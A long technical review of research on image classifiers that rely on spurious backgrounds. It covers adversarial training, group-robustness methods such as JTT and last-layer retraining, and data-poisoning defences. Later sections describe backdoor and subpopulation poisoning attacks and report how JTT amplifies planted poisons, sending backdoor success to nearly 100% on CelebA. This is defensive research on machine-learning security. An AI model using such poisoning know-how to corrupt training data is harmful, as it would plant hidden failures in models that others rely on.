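A network can learn useful features of the photographs before it comes to rely on a planted shortcut. With a random noise pattern for each class, the network's accuracy on clean images reached 66.6% before falling to 11.6%, so it must have learned such features first. It relied on the planted pattern later, presumably because the pattern predicted the correct label for every training image and could remove the remaining errors.

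Poisoned networks sometimes retain useful features. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues kept the internal features of poisoned networks and trained only a new final layer on 5,000 clean images. For the evasion-attack noise, this raised accuracy to nearly 70%, compared with 36% for an untrained network's features. For the random noise, accuracy reached 66.8%, but only with features saved early in training. For per-class error-minimising noise, accuracy was 34.1%, no better than with untrained features.

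These planted patterns were already competing with CIFAR-10's natural backgrounds, such as sky, grass and water. Because the patterns were both simple and completely reliable, the results do not show whether a planted pattern has to be easier to learn than a natural background or only more reliable.

The sky-and-grass example gives a reason to expect a planted pattern to compete with the background. With a standard loss, each image pushes the network towards a planted pattern in proportion to the prediction error on that image. Suppose the network has learned the backgrounds but nothing yet about the objects, and the attacker adds a pattern to some images of planes.

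| Background of the altered planes | Error when the other class is frog | Error when the other class is bird |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | 2% | 38% |
| Grass | 88% | 80% |
| Average over all planes | 18% | 44% |

If the other class is frog, the sky already identifies most planes, so learning the pattern reduces the error only a little. If the other class is bird, the error stays large because birds share that background, and the initial push towards the pattern is about 16 times as strong as with frogs for a plane in the sky. Over randomly chosen planes, it is about 2.4 times as strong. A shared background could therefore make a shortcut easier to plant, though for a different reason from the one proposed for targeted poisoning.

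Judging by the table, an attacker could also avoid the competition by putting the pattern on planes that break the usual correlation, such as those on grass, where the error is large with either class. The advantage would shrink as the network learned to recognise the planes themselves.

The studies of rare patterns and availability attacks described above do not test this prediction. Yang and colleagues' experiment with real settings removed the competing examples, and the availability attacks altered images regardless of their backgrounds. A researcher could test the prediction directly with the Waterbirds dataset by adding the same pattern to 20 images of waterbirds on water in one training set and 20 images of waterbirds on land in another, then measuring how strongly each network responds to the pattern. If the natural background competes with the planted shortcut, the pattern should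 have a larger effect when added to the land images. Repeating the experiment with both kinds of bird split evenly between land and water should remove most of the difference.

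## Does adversarial training make a model rely less on backgrounds?

Adversarial training teaches a model to resist small changes to an image. In tests published in 2022, it mostly made ImageNet models rely more on backgrounds, especially when the training attack had an l2 budget. The results for l-infinity budgets were mixed, and later theory suggests that this kind of training can reduce the use of a spurious feature under some conditions.

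### Why adversarial training might remove shortcuts

The expectation comes from an influential explanation of evasion attacks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that attacks work because datasets contain patterns that predict the label but that a small change can reverse. For a task with two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, they define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average,

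E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0,

and robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change *δ* within the budget,

E[min<sub>δ</sub> *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] > 0.

A useful but non-robust feature helps predict the label on unmodified images, but an attack can make it point to the wrong label. Standard training encourages the model to use every useful feature. Adversarial training calculates the loss on attacked images, so it discourages the model from using non-robust features.

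To show that non-robust features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network classified it as a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image as that class. To a person, the new training set looks almost entirely mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training. The small changes must therefore contain real information about the classes.

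In a second version, the new label depended on the true class. For example, all dogs might be labeled as horses. The animal's visible shape now consistently indicated the wrong class, but the network still scored 43.7%, well above the 10% expected from guessing.

If networks recognise backgrounds through non-robust features, adversarial training should make them stop using those backgrounds. But Ilyas and colleagues do not distinguish between core and spurious features. Their non-robust features remain useful on test images from the same source as the training images, and a spurious feature such as the grass behind a cow is useful on those images too.

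Their explanation may not cover every attack either, since they acknowledge earlier work that constructed adversarial images without using non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of model weights. Training against a blind spot does not necessarily change which features of the photograph a model uses. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines the more basic question of whether non-robust features are useful in the way that natural image features are.

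### A linear model with the opposite result

Moayeri and colleagues challenged the expectation in 2022, starting with a linear model. The quantity to predict is

*Y* = ⟨*X*, *θ*<sup>opt</sup>⟩ + *W*,

where *X* is a list of normally distributed features, *θ*<sup>opt</sup> contains the true weights and *W* is random noise. The true weights of all the spurious features are zero. With unlimited data, ordinary training would therefore learn to ignore those features, however strongly they correlate with the core ones.

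An attacker with a budget of *ε* in the l*p* norm adds a change *δ* to the features, which moves the prediction by ⟨*δ*, *θ*⟩. The largest possible movement is *ε*‖*θ*‖<sub>q</sub>, where 1/*p* + 1/*q* = 1. The norm on the weights is called the dual of the norm on the attack. The attacker moves the prediction in whichever direction increases the existing error, so the worst squared error is

(|*Y* − ⟨*X*, *θ*⟩| + *ε*‖*θ*‖<sub>q</sub>)².

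Averaging over the normal distributions gives the adversarial loss in their theorem:

*L*(*θ*) = (1 − 2/π) *σ*<sub>θ</sub>² + (√(2/π) *σ*<sub>θ</sub> + *ε*‖*θ*‖<sub>q</sub>)².

Here *σ*<sub>θ</sub>² is the mean squared error without an attack. The model can reduce the loss by predicting more accurately or by having weights with a smaller dual norm. For an l1 attack, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight. For an l2 attack, it is the l2 norm, and for an l-infinity attack, it is the sum of the absolute weights.

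Suppose there is one core feature and one spurious feature, and the two are always equal. The weights (1, 0), which use only the core feature, and (½, ½), which use both equally, then give the same predictions. But they differ in how far an attacker can move the prediction per unit of budget:

- Under an l2 attack, the attacker's gain falls from 1 to √(½² + ½²) ≈ 0.71.
- Under an l1 attack, it falls from 1 to 0.5.
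- Under an l-infinity attack, it stays at 1.

Spreading weight across the two features protects the model only if the attacker has to divide the perturbation budget between them. An l-infinity attacker can use the full budget on both.

The l-infinity result depends on the size of the spurious feature. If the spurious feature is always three times the core feature, the weights (0, ⅓) still give the same predictions and reduce the attacker's gain to ⅓. The table shows the weights that minimise the gain without changing the predictions.

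| Size of the spurious feature | l1 attack: weights, gain | l2 attack: weights, gain | l-infinity attack: weights, gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of the core feature | (0.75, 0.75), 0.75 | (0.90, 0.30), 0.95 | (1, 0), 1 |
| Equal to the core feature | (0.50, 0.50), 0.50 | (0.50, 0.50), 0.71 | Any division, 1 |
| Three times the core feature | (0.25, 0.25), 0.25 | (0.10, 0.30), 0.32 | (0, 0.33), 0.33 |

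The best weights under l1 and l2 attacks always include the spurious feature, even when it is small, but under l-infinity attacks they use only the larger feature.

Relying slightly on a real background adds little error, even though the background is imperfectly correlated with the object. Suppose the object and background features each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Moving a tenth of the weight to the background, from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1), adds only 0.002 to the squared error and reduces the l2 attacker's gain by 9%. With an l-infinity budget, the same move adds the same error but doesn't reduce the attacker's gain.

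Moayeri and colleagues confirmed this pattern numerically with two core and three spurious features. As the l1 or l2 budget grew, the spurious features took a larger share of the squared weights. In further tests with an l1 budget, this share levelled off at the proportion of features that were spurious, such as 60% when six of ten were. With an l-infinity budget, the model did not use the spurious features until the researchers made those features larger.

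They also compared these models with ones that could use only core features. When they disturbed the correlations, the models with access to every feature were consistently more vulnerable.

### Tests on ImageNet networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested whether real networks behave the same way by comparing each of twenty adversarially trained networks with an ordinary network of the same design. The twenty were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with five l2 budgets, from 0.25 to 5, and five l-infinity budgets, from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

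On ImageNet-9, a network's background gap is the accuracy it loses when the new backgrounds come from random classes instead of the same class. Nine of the ten l2-trained networks had a larger gap than the ordinary networks, but only five of the ten l-infinity-trained networks did. The ResNet-50 with the largest l2 budget had a gap of 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

For Waterbirds, the researchers froze the networks' internal features, trained a new final layer, and compared accuracy on birds shown against matching and mismatched backgrounds. The accuracy gap was larger than the ordinary network's in all ten l2-trained networks and six of the ten l-infinity-trained ones. It grew almost steadily with the perturbation budget.

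An alternative explanation is that adversarial training makes networks less accurate overall. The ResNet-50 trained with the largest l2 budget classified 56.1% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75.8% for the normally trained version. Xiao and colleagues had already found that less accurate networks tend to have larger background gaps.

The effect was stronger for the l2-trained networks, as the linear model predicts, and lower accuracy cannot explain this difference. The ResNet-50 trained with the largest l-infinity budget was slightly less accurate than its l2 counterpart, at 54.5%, and each of the other l2 budgets also had an l-infinity counterpart with similar accuracy.

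### Two kinds of changed image

Moayeri and colleagues also used two datasets to separate reliance on spurious features from a general loss of accuracy. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet pictures with added noise, blur and similar damage, which affects objects and backgrounds equally and leaves their usual pairing in place. ObjectNet, which shares 113 classes with ImageNet, contains workers' photographs of household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

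Networks with and without adversarial training kept roughly the same fraction of their ordinary ImageNet accuracy on ImageNet-C. On ObjectNet, the adversarially trained networks kept a smaller fraction, so their generally lower accuracy cannot explain their whole loss on ObjectNet.

Moayeri and colleagues treat this as evidence that spurious features are the cause, but ObjectNet changes more than the background. A chair photographed from above shows a different outline, which is part of the object. An adversarially trained network may depend more on the usual outline, which would produce the same result. The ImageNet-9 comparison is better evidence about backgrounds because the objects stay the same.

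### How distinct the backgrounds are

The researchers also tested whether noise does more harm on the object or on its surroundings. They used RIVAL10, which groups 20 ImageNet classes into ten broad ones, and a version of Salient ImageNet with all 1,000 classes. With larger l2 budgets, networks became relatively less sensitive to the object on both datasets. With larger l-infinity budgets, this happened only on RIVAL10.

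Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the number of classes explains the difference. Ten broad classes have distinct backgrounds, so only a large change makes one background look typical of another class. Among 1,000 classes, some other class usually has a similar background, and a small change may be enough. In terms of the linear model, the backgrounds in Salient ImageNet are small spurious features, which l-infinity training does not encourage the network to use.

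This explanation is a conjecture. If it is right, adversarial training should increase the use of sky more for telling planes from frogs than for telling planes from birds. Sky differs greatly from the usual surroundings of frogs, so it is a large spurious feature for the first pair. It should be a small one for the second, because birds often appear against sky too. Averages over all classes cannot show whether the two pairs differ in this way.

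The results for l2 training also held in other architectures. Moayeri and colleagues tested ten adversarially trained Wide ResNet-50 networks, and the one with the largest l2 budget had a background gap 50% larger than the ordinary version's. Five other architectures, including VGG16 and DenseNet, also relied more on spurious features after l2 training.

Some of the l-infinity-trained Wide ResNets had smaller gaps than the ordinary network. This may be partly because their overall accuracy was lower, so they had less to lose. Moayeri and colleagues also point out that their theory cannot explain a reduction in reliance on spurious features, because ordinary training already ignores those features in the linear model.

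All these networks are convolutional designs that were already familiar in 2022. Fatima and colleagues found that newer models, such as ConvNeXt and vision transformers, also lose accuracy when the background changes. That finding is for models without adversarial training, so it does not show whether adversarial training would increase the drop in accuracy.

### When a colour cue helps a model resist attacks

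If backgrounds can protect a model from small changes, adding a spurious feature to the training data should improve accuracy under attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images, usually red for one half of the classes and green for the other, and found this improvement on attacked images that kept the tint.

The size of the tint helps explain the result. Moayeri and colleagues raised one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, about eight times the common l-infinity budget of 8/255. To turn a red tint into a green one, an attacker would have to lower every red value by 0.25 and raise every green value by 0.25. An attacker limited to 8/255 can make only about an eighth of that change, so the tint still indicates the correct half of the classes.

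The tint should protect some class pairs much more than others, as in the sky-and-grass example. Airplanes and birds are both in the first half of the CIFAR-10 classes, so they usually had the same tint. Frogs are in the second half and usually had the other one. A network could use the tint to resist an attack that turned a plane into a frog, but not one that turned a plane into a bird.

The protection also depends on the attacker not changing the tint. An attacker who could recolour the whole image would not need a subtle attack, because the network has learned to associate red with one set of classes and green with the other. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment is contrived, but it contradicts the general claim that spurious features make models vulnerable to small perturbations.

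### When can adversarial training reduce reliance?

More recent theory starts with a model that already uses the spurious feature. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies a task with two labels, one core feature and one spurious feature. (A different Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal.) The spurious feature agrees with the label in a chosen share of the training examples. Each feature forms two normally distributed clusters, and the researchers vary the distance between them, which determines how easy the feature is to learn.

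Ordinary adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes at every step. Wang and colleagues therefore train one linear classifier on clean data, use it to alter all the training examples once, and train a second classifier on the result. They then compare the two on test data where the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to learn than the core feature, both l2 and l-infinity perturbations made the second classifier less accurate than the first. But l-infinity perturbations improved accuracy when the correlation was moderate, across a wide range of feature difficulties, and when the correlation was strong but the core feature was easier to learn than the spurious one. The l2 perturbations gave no consistent improvement.

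A simplified example shows how the two norms can have opposite effects. Suppose the core feature averages 2 in the direction of the correct label, and the spurious feature averages 1 in the examples where it agrees with the label. The first classifier gives them weights of 2 and 0.5. An l-infinity attack with a budget of 0.5 reduces both features by 0.5. An l2 attack of comparable size, √2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.71, reduces each feature in proportion to its weight.

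| Training data | Core feature | Spurious feature | Spurious divided by core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| After the l-infinity attack | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| After the l2 attack | 1.31 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

The l-infinity attack removes half of the spurious signal but only a quarter of the core signal, so the core feature becomes relatively more useful to the second classifier. The l2 attack concentrates on the core feature because the first classifier relied on it most. If the spurious feature had averaged 2 and the core feature 1, the l-infinity attack would have made the spurious feature relatively more useful instead.

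When the correlation is moderate, the training examples that break it also give the second classifier more evidence against relying on the spurious feature. In these examples, the feature points to the wrong label, and the attack makes it do so more strongly.

Wang and colleagues obtained similar results with ordinary adversarial training, where the attack changes at each step. But all their experiments used synthetic data with two features and a linear classifier. They did not test photographs, partly because it is hard to measure how easy a real background is to learn compared with an object.

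Their results may explain why Moayeri and colleagues found mixed effects for l-infinity training. Some ImageNet backgrounds are probably easier to learn than the object and others harder, so the same training could increase reliance on some and reduce it on others. Measuring the change separately for each class could test this.

### Other forms of adversarial training

Adversarial training might reduce reliance on backgrounds more effectively with a different attack. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, note that small perturbations made separately for each image are poorly suited to background correlations, and instead use one perturbation for all the images from the same setting. For example, photographs taken on grass share a broad green area but show different animals. A perturbation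 that has to work on every photograph should therefore affect the grass more than any particular animal.

Xin and colleagues trained networks on Mixed-Same and tested them on Mixed-Rand, where the backgrounds are random. The shared perturbation raised accuracy from 71.9% to 72.6%. They describe this as effective removal of background information, but a gain of 0.7 points is small and could vary from one training run to another.

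Another variant, inverse adversarial training, seems to make the problem worse. It adds images altered to make the network more confident in the correct label, and uses the network's predictions on them to guide its predictions on the attacked images. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, used attention maps to estimate which parts of an image a network was using. As they strengthened the confidence-raising change, attention moved from the object towards the background, and it moved further than in a network with standard adversarial training.

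The comparison suggests that a confident prediction is not necessarily based on the object. For example, the easiest way to increase a network's confidence that a picture shows a duck may be to make the lake behind it look more like a lake. However, the comparison does not include an ordinary network, and attention maps are an indirect measure of what a network uses.

Luo and colleagues also removed the backgrounds from 50 images of each ImageNet class. Accuracy fell substantially for some classes but hardly changed or even rose for others. They call the backgrounds in the first group "supportive" and argue that a defence should preserve them. Their method estimates whether each image's background helps or misleads the model and adjusts training accordingly. They report that it is more accurate than comparable methods, both with and without attacks.

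Keeping helpful backgrounds makes sense if future photographs will have the same backgrounds as the training images. But an attacker who can change the background would choose to replace the helpful ones.

Other researchers use causal methods to look for features that a model should keep. *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (2021) adds a training penalty based on a causal diagram of how images lead to labels. In *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, Kim, Lee and Ro (2023) use instrumental variables, a statistical method for separating a cause from hidden influences, to estimate causal features in adversarially trained networks. These features are closely related to correct predictions under attack.

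A feature can help a network predict correctly under attack without being a core feature, as the tint did in the colour-cue experiment. To show that a method has found the object, researchers need to change the background and check whether the features still work.

### What can a small change reverse?

The work of Ilyas and colleagues and that of Moayeri and colleagues are compatible, because whether a feature is robust and whether it is spurious are separate questions. Likely examples of each combination are:

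| | A small change can reverse it | A small change cannot reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature | Fine texture of an animal's fur | Outline of a plane |
| Spurious feature | Faint noise from a particular camera | Blue sky behind a plane |

Adversarial training discourages the use of features in the left column, whether core or spurious. The network must replace the lost information with features from the right column, which include the sky as well as the outline. Adversarial training would therefore make a network that had been using camera noise less dependent on spurious features, but it might make one that had been using fur more dependent on them.

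The division between robust and non-robust features is less clear inside a network. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features may respond to small parts of robust ones, such as a dog's nose, rather than to meaningless quirks of the dataset. Similarly, a network might recognise a grass background by the fine pattern of the blades, which a small change can disguise. Adversarial training would then discourage the network from using this pattern, but it could switch to using the grass's colour.

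Some evidence suggests that small perturbations carry information about backgrounds. In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) used Waterbirds to repeat the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. They altered images so that a network would give them a chosen label, then trained new networks on the altered images with those labels. This differs from adversarial training, which keeps the correct labels.

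The table gives accuracy in per cent on unaltered test images.

| Training images | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 87.6 | 65.0 |
| l2 perturbations with the chosen labels | 86.1 | 56.6 |
| l-infinity perturbations with the chosen labels | 86.0 | 61.7 |
| Plausible changes with the chosen labels | 86.5 | 76.1 |

The networks trained on l2 perturbations did almost as well on average as the ordinary network, but eight points worse on the worst group. They apparently learned more about the background from the perturbations than the ordinary network learned from the photographs. The difference for l-infinity perturbations was only about three points, with standard deviations of 1.5 to 2.5 points across runs, so it is less certain.

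The last row shows networks trained on images in which few pixels were changed and the result stayed similar to real examples of the chosen class. Sadiku and colleagues found that these networks focused more on the bird. What a network learns from small changes therefore depends on both their size and how they are made.

A more direct test would use two versions of Waterbirds with the same birds and 95% correlation. In one, land and water backgrounds would differ only in a faint texture, within the attacker's budget. In the other, they would differ strongly in colour, by more than the attacker could reverse. If the explanation based on small changes is right, adversarial training should improve worst-group accuracy in the first version and reduce it in the second.

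## Do defences against shortcuts and defences against poisoning work together?

Defences against shortcuts and defences against poisoning often conflict. Several defences against shortcuts give more weight to training images that are hard for a network to learn, while several defences against poisoning discard such images. A genuine photograph of a waterbird on land and a poisoned image can both be hard to learn, so upweighting can strengthen an attack, and discarding can remove the images that teach a network to rely on the bird rather than the background. Defences that use other information, such as a trusted set of balanced photographs, may avoid this conflict, but there is little direct evidence.

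### Giving more weight to the exceptions

In Waterbirds, 240 of the 4,795 training images break the correlation between bird type and background. A developer who has background labels can use group DRO, which concentrates training on whichever of the four bird-background groups currently has the highest loss.

Most datasets have no background labels, so other methods guess which images are the exceptions. Just Train Twice (JTT), from 2021, does this in three steps:

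1. Train a network with strong regularisation or for a short time, so that it cannot memorise the exceptions.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second network on a dataset in which each collected image appears many times, for example 100.

The first network relies heavily on the background, so it tends to misclassify images whose background is typical of another class. If it fitted every training image, there would be no mistakes to collect. GEORGE (2020) instead clusters the network's internal representations of each class, treats the clusters as groups and applies group DRO to them.

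JTT identifies the exceptions only roughly. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that it collected about 95% of the waterbirds on land, 37% of the landbirds on water and 5% of the images with the usual background. Because most images have the usual background, it collected about 230 of them and about 120 exceptions. JTT still raises accuracy on the worst group considerably.

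### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background to classify birds may still have learned what the birds look like. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background, then tested them on the same kinds of birds against plain grey backgrounds. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

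| Training birds on their usual background | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

Even the network that had never seen an exception recognised the birds once the background was gone. Some of this ability may come from its earlier training on ImageNet, which contains many birds. But the researchers found much the same in networks without that advantage, using images that stacked a simple picture on a harder one, as in the digit-and-vehicle experiment described earlier. Some of these networks scored 0% on the worst group, yet represented the harder picture well enough for a new last layer to use it. The exception was the hardest case, which used CIFAR-10 vehicles and a perfect correlation.

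If the network has learned the right features but gives them too little weight, a developer only has to change the weights. Kirichenko and colleagues train a network normally, then replace its last layer with one trained on a small dataset with equal numbers of images from each group. For Waterbirds, they took these images from the validation set. They averaged the weights of layers trained on ten random balanced subsets and used a penalty that encourages the new layer to ignore irrelevant features.

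The table compares the methods on Waterbirds, using figures that Kirichenko and colleagues report.

| Method | Images that need group labels | Worst group (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9 | 98.1 |
| JTT | Validation images, for tuning | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation images | 91.4 | 93.5 |
| New last layer | Validation images | 92.9 | 94.2 |

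A new last layer raises accuracy on the worst group by 18 points but lowers average accuracy by four. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, where 95% of birds have their usual background. A developer whose users take photographs with a similar mix of backgrounds would therefore see the four-point loss and very little of the gain.

### Making new exceptions

Retraining the last layer does not help if there are no exceptions to retrain it on. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* introduces a method, AutoBackSwap, that makes them:

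1. People mark which patches of a few hundred images contain the object. For Waterbirds, 287 images were enough.
2. A small network learns from these images to separate object from background, and does so for the whole training set.
3. An image generator fills the hole that each object leaves in its background.
4. During training, the program pastes each object onto a background drawn from a random class, after resizing, moving and rotating the object.

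When the training set had no minority images, ordinary training scored 33.4% on the worst group, last-layer retraining scored 15.1%, and AutoBackSwap scored 92.2%. AutoBackSwap beat the next best method by 13.1 points, even though that method had exact outlines of every bird. With the usual 240 minority images in the training set, AutoBackSwap was still the best, but by only about two points.

Marking some background along with the bird did little harm, but leaving out parts of the bird reduced accuracy sharply, presumably because those parts ended up in the backgrounds. Filling the holes with a picture's average colour instead of generated scenery lowered accuracy by about two points.

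Waterbirds is a favourable test, because its test images are also birds pasted onto scenery. On the generated pictures of Spawrious, worst-group accuracy was 0 to 38 points higher than with ordinary training, depending on which of the six tasks was tested. Separating the object can also fail when the object is small, which is when the background matters most. *DDB* (2025), which uses an image generator to balance datasets, reports that its masking model often picked out the wrong part of the picture when a dog was small.

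It is unclear how much replacing backgrounds during training lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. Training on random backgrounds lowered accuracy on unedited ImageNet-9 images by 13 points, mostly because the training images were crudely edited. AutoBackSwap scored about 95% overall on Waterbirds, slightly more than ordinary training, but half the images of each kind of bird in that test set have an unusual background, so the set doesn't represent ordinary photographs.

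### Why a rare image looks like poison

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues divide poisoning defences into three types, according to whether they assume that poisons are hard to learn, easy to learn, or different from a small set of images known to be clean. EPIc, a defence of the first type, repeatedly computes each image's gradient during training and drops images whose gradients are unlike those of the others.

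Suppose a network relies mainly on the background, and an attacker has added a trigger to some images of landbirds on land and relabelled them "waterbird". The probabilities below are invented examples of the network's predictions for three images labelled "waterbird".

| Image labelled "waterbird" | Probability of "waterbird" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 98% | 0.02 |
| Waterbird on land | 10% | 2.30 |
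| Landbird on land with trigger (poison) | 2% | 3.91 |

The correctly labelled waterbird on land and the mislabelled, poisoned landbird both combine a land background with the label "waterbird". The images differ in the bird and the trigger, but this network hardly uses the bird and has not yet learned the trigger. Both therefore have a high loss and an unusual gradient.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* proves that this happens early in training, in a simplified model with two classes. A network that has learned nothing has a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on every image. If

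*β*<sub>s</sub>(2*α* − 1) > *β*<sub>c</sub>,

the expected loss soon falls below 0.69 for images that follow the correlation and rises above it for images that break it. Here *β*<sub>s</sub> and *β*<sub>c</sub> are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and *α* is the share of images that follow the correlation. With *α* = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, the background only has to be about 11% stronger than the bird. Any score based on the loss then sorts images by their background, however typical the bird.

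### What happens when a defence amplifies poison

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested this conflict on Waterbirds and on CelebA, which has 162,770 training photographs of faces. The task in CelebA is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the spurious feature is gender, because only about 1% of the images show blond men. The CelebA results are therefore not direct evidence about backgrounds. The researchers used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and repeated each experiment three times.

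They ran three attacks:

- A backdoor attack put a white square of 25 by 25 pixels near the corner of some images and changed their labels. These made up 1% of the training set.
- A subpopulation attack relabelled images from one group to reduce accuracy on that group. These made up 2%.
- Gradient matching altered 1% of the images, with their labels unchanged, to make the network misclassify five chosen test images.

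To isolate the effect of amplification, they ran JTT and GEORGE as designed and then again with the poisons left in the training data but not amplified. The table gives attack success in per cent, which for the subpopulation attack is the relative fall in accuracy on the targeted group.

| Method | Dataset | Attack | Poisons not amplified | Method as designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | CelebA | Backdoor | 0.3 | 97.7 |
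| JTT | Waterbirds | Backdoor | 0.5 | 20.4 |
| JTT | Waterbirds | Subpopulation | 0.8 | 31.4 |
| JTT | Waterbirds | Gradient matching | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| GEORGE | Waterbirds | Backdoor | 0.4 | 15.8 |

In the CelebA test, JTT raised the backdoor's success rate from near zero to nearly 100%. The effect on Waterbirds was much smaller but still large enough to matter. The result for gradient matching is weak evidence because there were only 15 attempts (five targets in each of three runs), and the two figures correspond to two and three successes.

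The success rate of the Waterbirds backdoor rose from 20.4% to 66.6% when JTT repeated each collected image 20 times instead of 100, which the researchers describe as surprising. It rose to 70.6% with a ResNet-50. With 0.4% poison instead of 1%, the attack succeeded only 3.5% of the time.

JTT collected 98.5% of the backdoor poisons in Waterbirds and a slightly smaller share of the genuine waterbirds on land. In three versions of Spawrious, it collected at least 97% of the poisons.

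The attacker in the main experiments knew which groups were easiest to learn and made the poisons from them. An attacker without this knowledge did nearly as well on CelebA, succeeding in 90.7% or 97.3% of cases depending on which class the poisons came from. But poisons made from blond men succeeded in only 0.1% of cases, probably because JTT collects poisons that contradict the gender shortcut, and a blond man relabelled "not blond" has the label that the shortcut predicts.

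### Can the loss tell them apart?

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove a result about methods that select images by their loss. Suppose there are two classes, and the group that the first network classifies most confidently is landbirds on land, with an average probability of 99% for the correct label. Suppose also that every other group has an average below 99% for the wrong label, and so above 1% for the correct one. Poisons made by relabelling the landbirds on land have an average of only 1% for their new label, so they are harder for the network than even the rarest genuine group.

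To extend this from averages to single images, the theorem assumes that the probabilities vary equally in both groups, with a standard deviation *σ*. A genuine image has a lower loss than a poison with probability above 1 − *ε* if

*σ* ≤ √(1/√(1 − *ε*) − 1) · (*μ*<sub>c</sub> − *μ*<sub>p</sub>)/2,

where *μ*<sub>c</sub> and *μ*<sub>p</sub> are the average probabilities for the genuine group and the poisons. This is a demanding condition. For a 90% chance, *σ* can be at most about 0.12 times the difference between the averages. If those are 10% and 2%, the standard deviation has to be below one percentage point.

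The theorem shows that a method which amplifies every image above a certain loss will amplify the poisons along with the genuine exceptions. It does not rule out using loss to separate the two. If the poisons had the highest losses, a developer could discard those images and amplify the ones just below them. But nobody would know where to set the cutoff between the two groups, and poisons with correct labels may not have higher losses than the genuine exceptions.

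### What happens when a defence discards exceptions

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested EPIc in a similar way, first as designed and then with a rule against discarding any minority image. As designed, it discarded images of waterbirds on land at about the same rate as poisoned images, and eventually discarded most of both. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over three runs.

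| Dataset | Attack | Minority images protected | EPIc as designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 10% sample | Backdoor | 54.8 ± 3.2 | 40.5 ± 4.5 |
| Waterbirds | Backdoor | 59.0 ± 2.5 | 55.8 ± 6.0 |
| Waterbirds | Subpopulation | 59.1 ± 3.0 | 55.3 ± 3.2 |
| Waterbirds | Gradient matching | 50.2 ± 2.0 | 43.5 ± 7.8 |

The drop from 55% to 41% was measured on a random tenth of CelebA. The gap shrank to nine points with a fifth of the dataset, four with half, and just over two with all of it, which is less than the variation between runs. The differences on Waterbirds are also within or close to that variation, though they are all in the same direction. The evidence for this half of the conflict is therefore weaker than the evidence for the amplification of poisons.

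Average accuracy would not have revealed the damage. On the CelebA sample it was 93.9% with the minority images protected and 94.0% without.

The researchers found larger losses in federated learning, where some defences limit the influence of participants whose changes to the model are unusual, for example by taking the median of all the changes. Taking the median reduced worst-group accuracy by 24 points without reducing average accuracy. In four tests of two other defences, worst-group accuracy fell by 43 to 55 points, but the results varied a lot between runs, and average accuracy fell as well.

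### Why combining the two fell short

The obvious remedy is to stop the group method from amplifying images that the poisoning defence has flagged. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested this by running EPIc and then JTT on Waterbirds with the backdoor attack. They stopped EPIc at three different points, since it flags more images the longer it runs.

When EPIc stopped early, it missed enough poisons for JTT to amplify the attack. When it ran for longer, it also flagged the waterbirds on land, so JTT had few genuine exceptions left to amplify. Reducing attack success below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points.

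With a perfect version of EPIc that flagged only the poisons, the same combination kept worst-group accuracy above 80% and attack success below 1%, so the two goals are compatible. With the real EPIc, the combination fails because EPIc and JTT rely on similar signals, and using both adds little information about which hard images are genuine.

### Defences that use a different signal

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues argue that several other group methods would have the same weakness, including ones that look for disagreement between networks, because hard images tend to cause disagreement too. They tested one of these methods, a variant of last-layer retraining that chooses weights by loss instead of group labels. A subpopulation attack with 1% poison had a success rate of 14.4% against it and 5.3% against ordinary training.

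Group labels avoid the need to guess, but they protect against relabelled poisons only if the person who records the background also checks the bird. Otherwise, a landbird on land with the label "waterbird" would go into the group "waterbirds on land", and group DRO would give it as much weight as the real waterbirds there. In the Waterbirds backdoor experiment, poisons would make up about 45% of that group.

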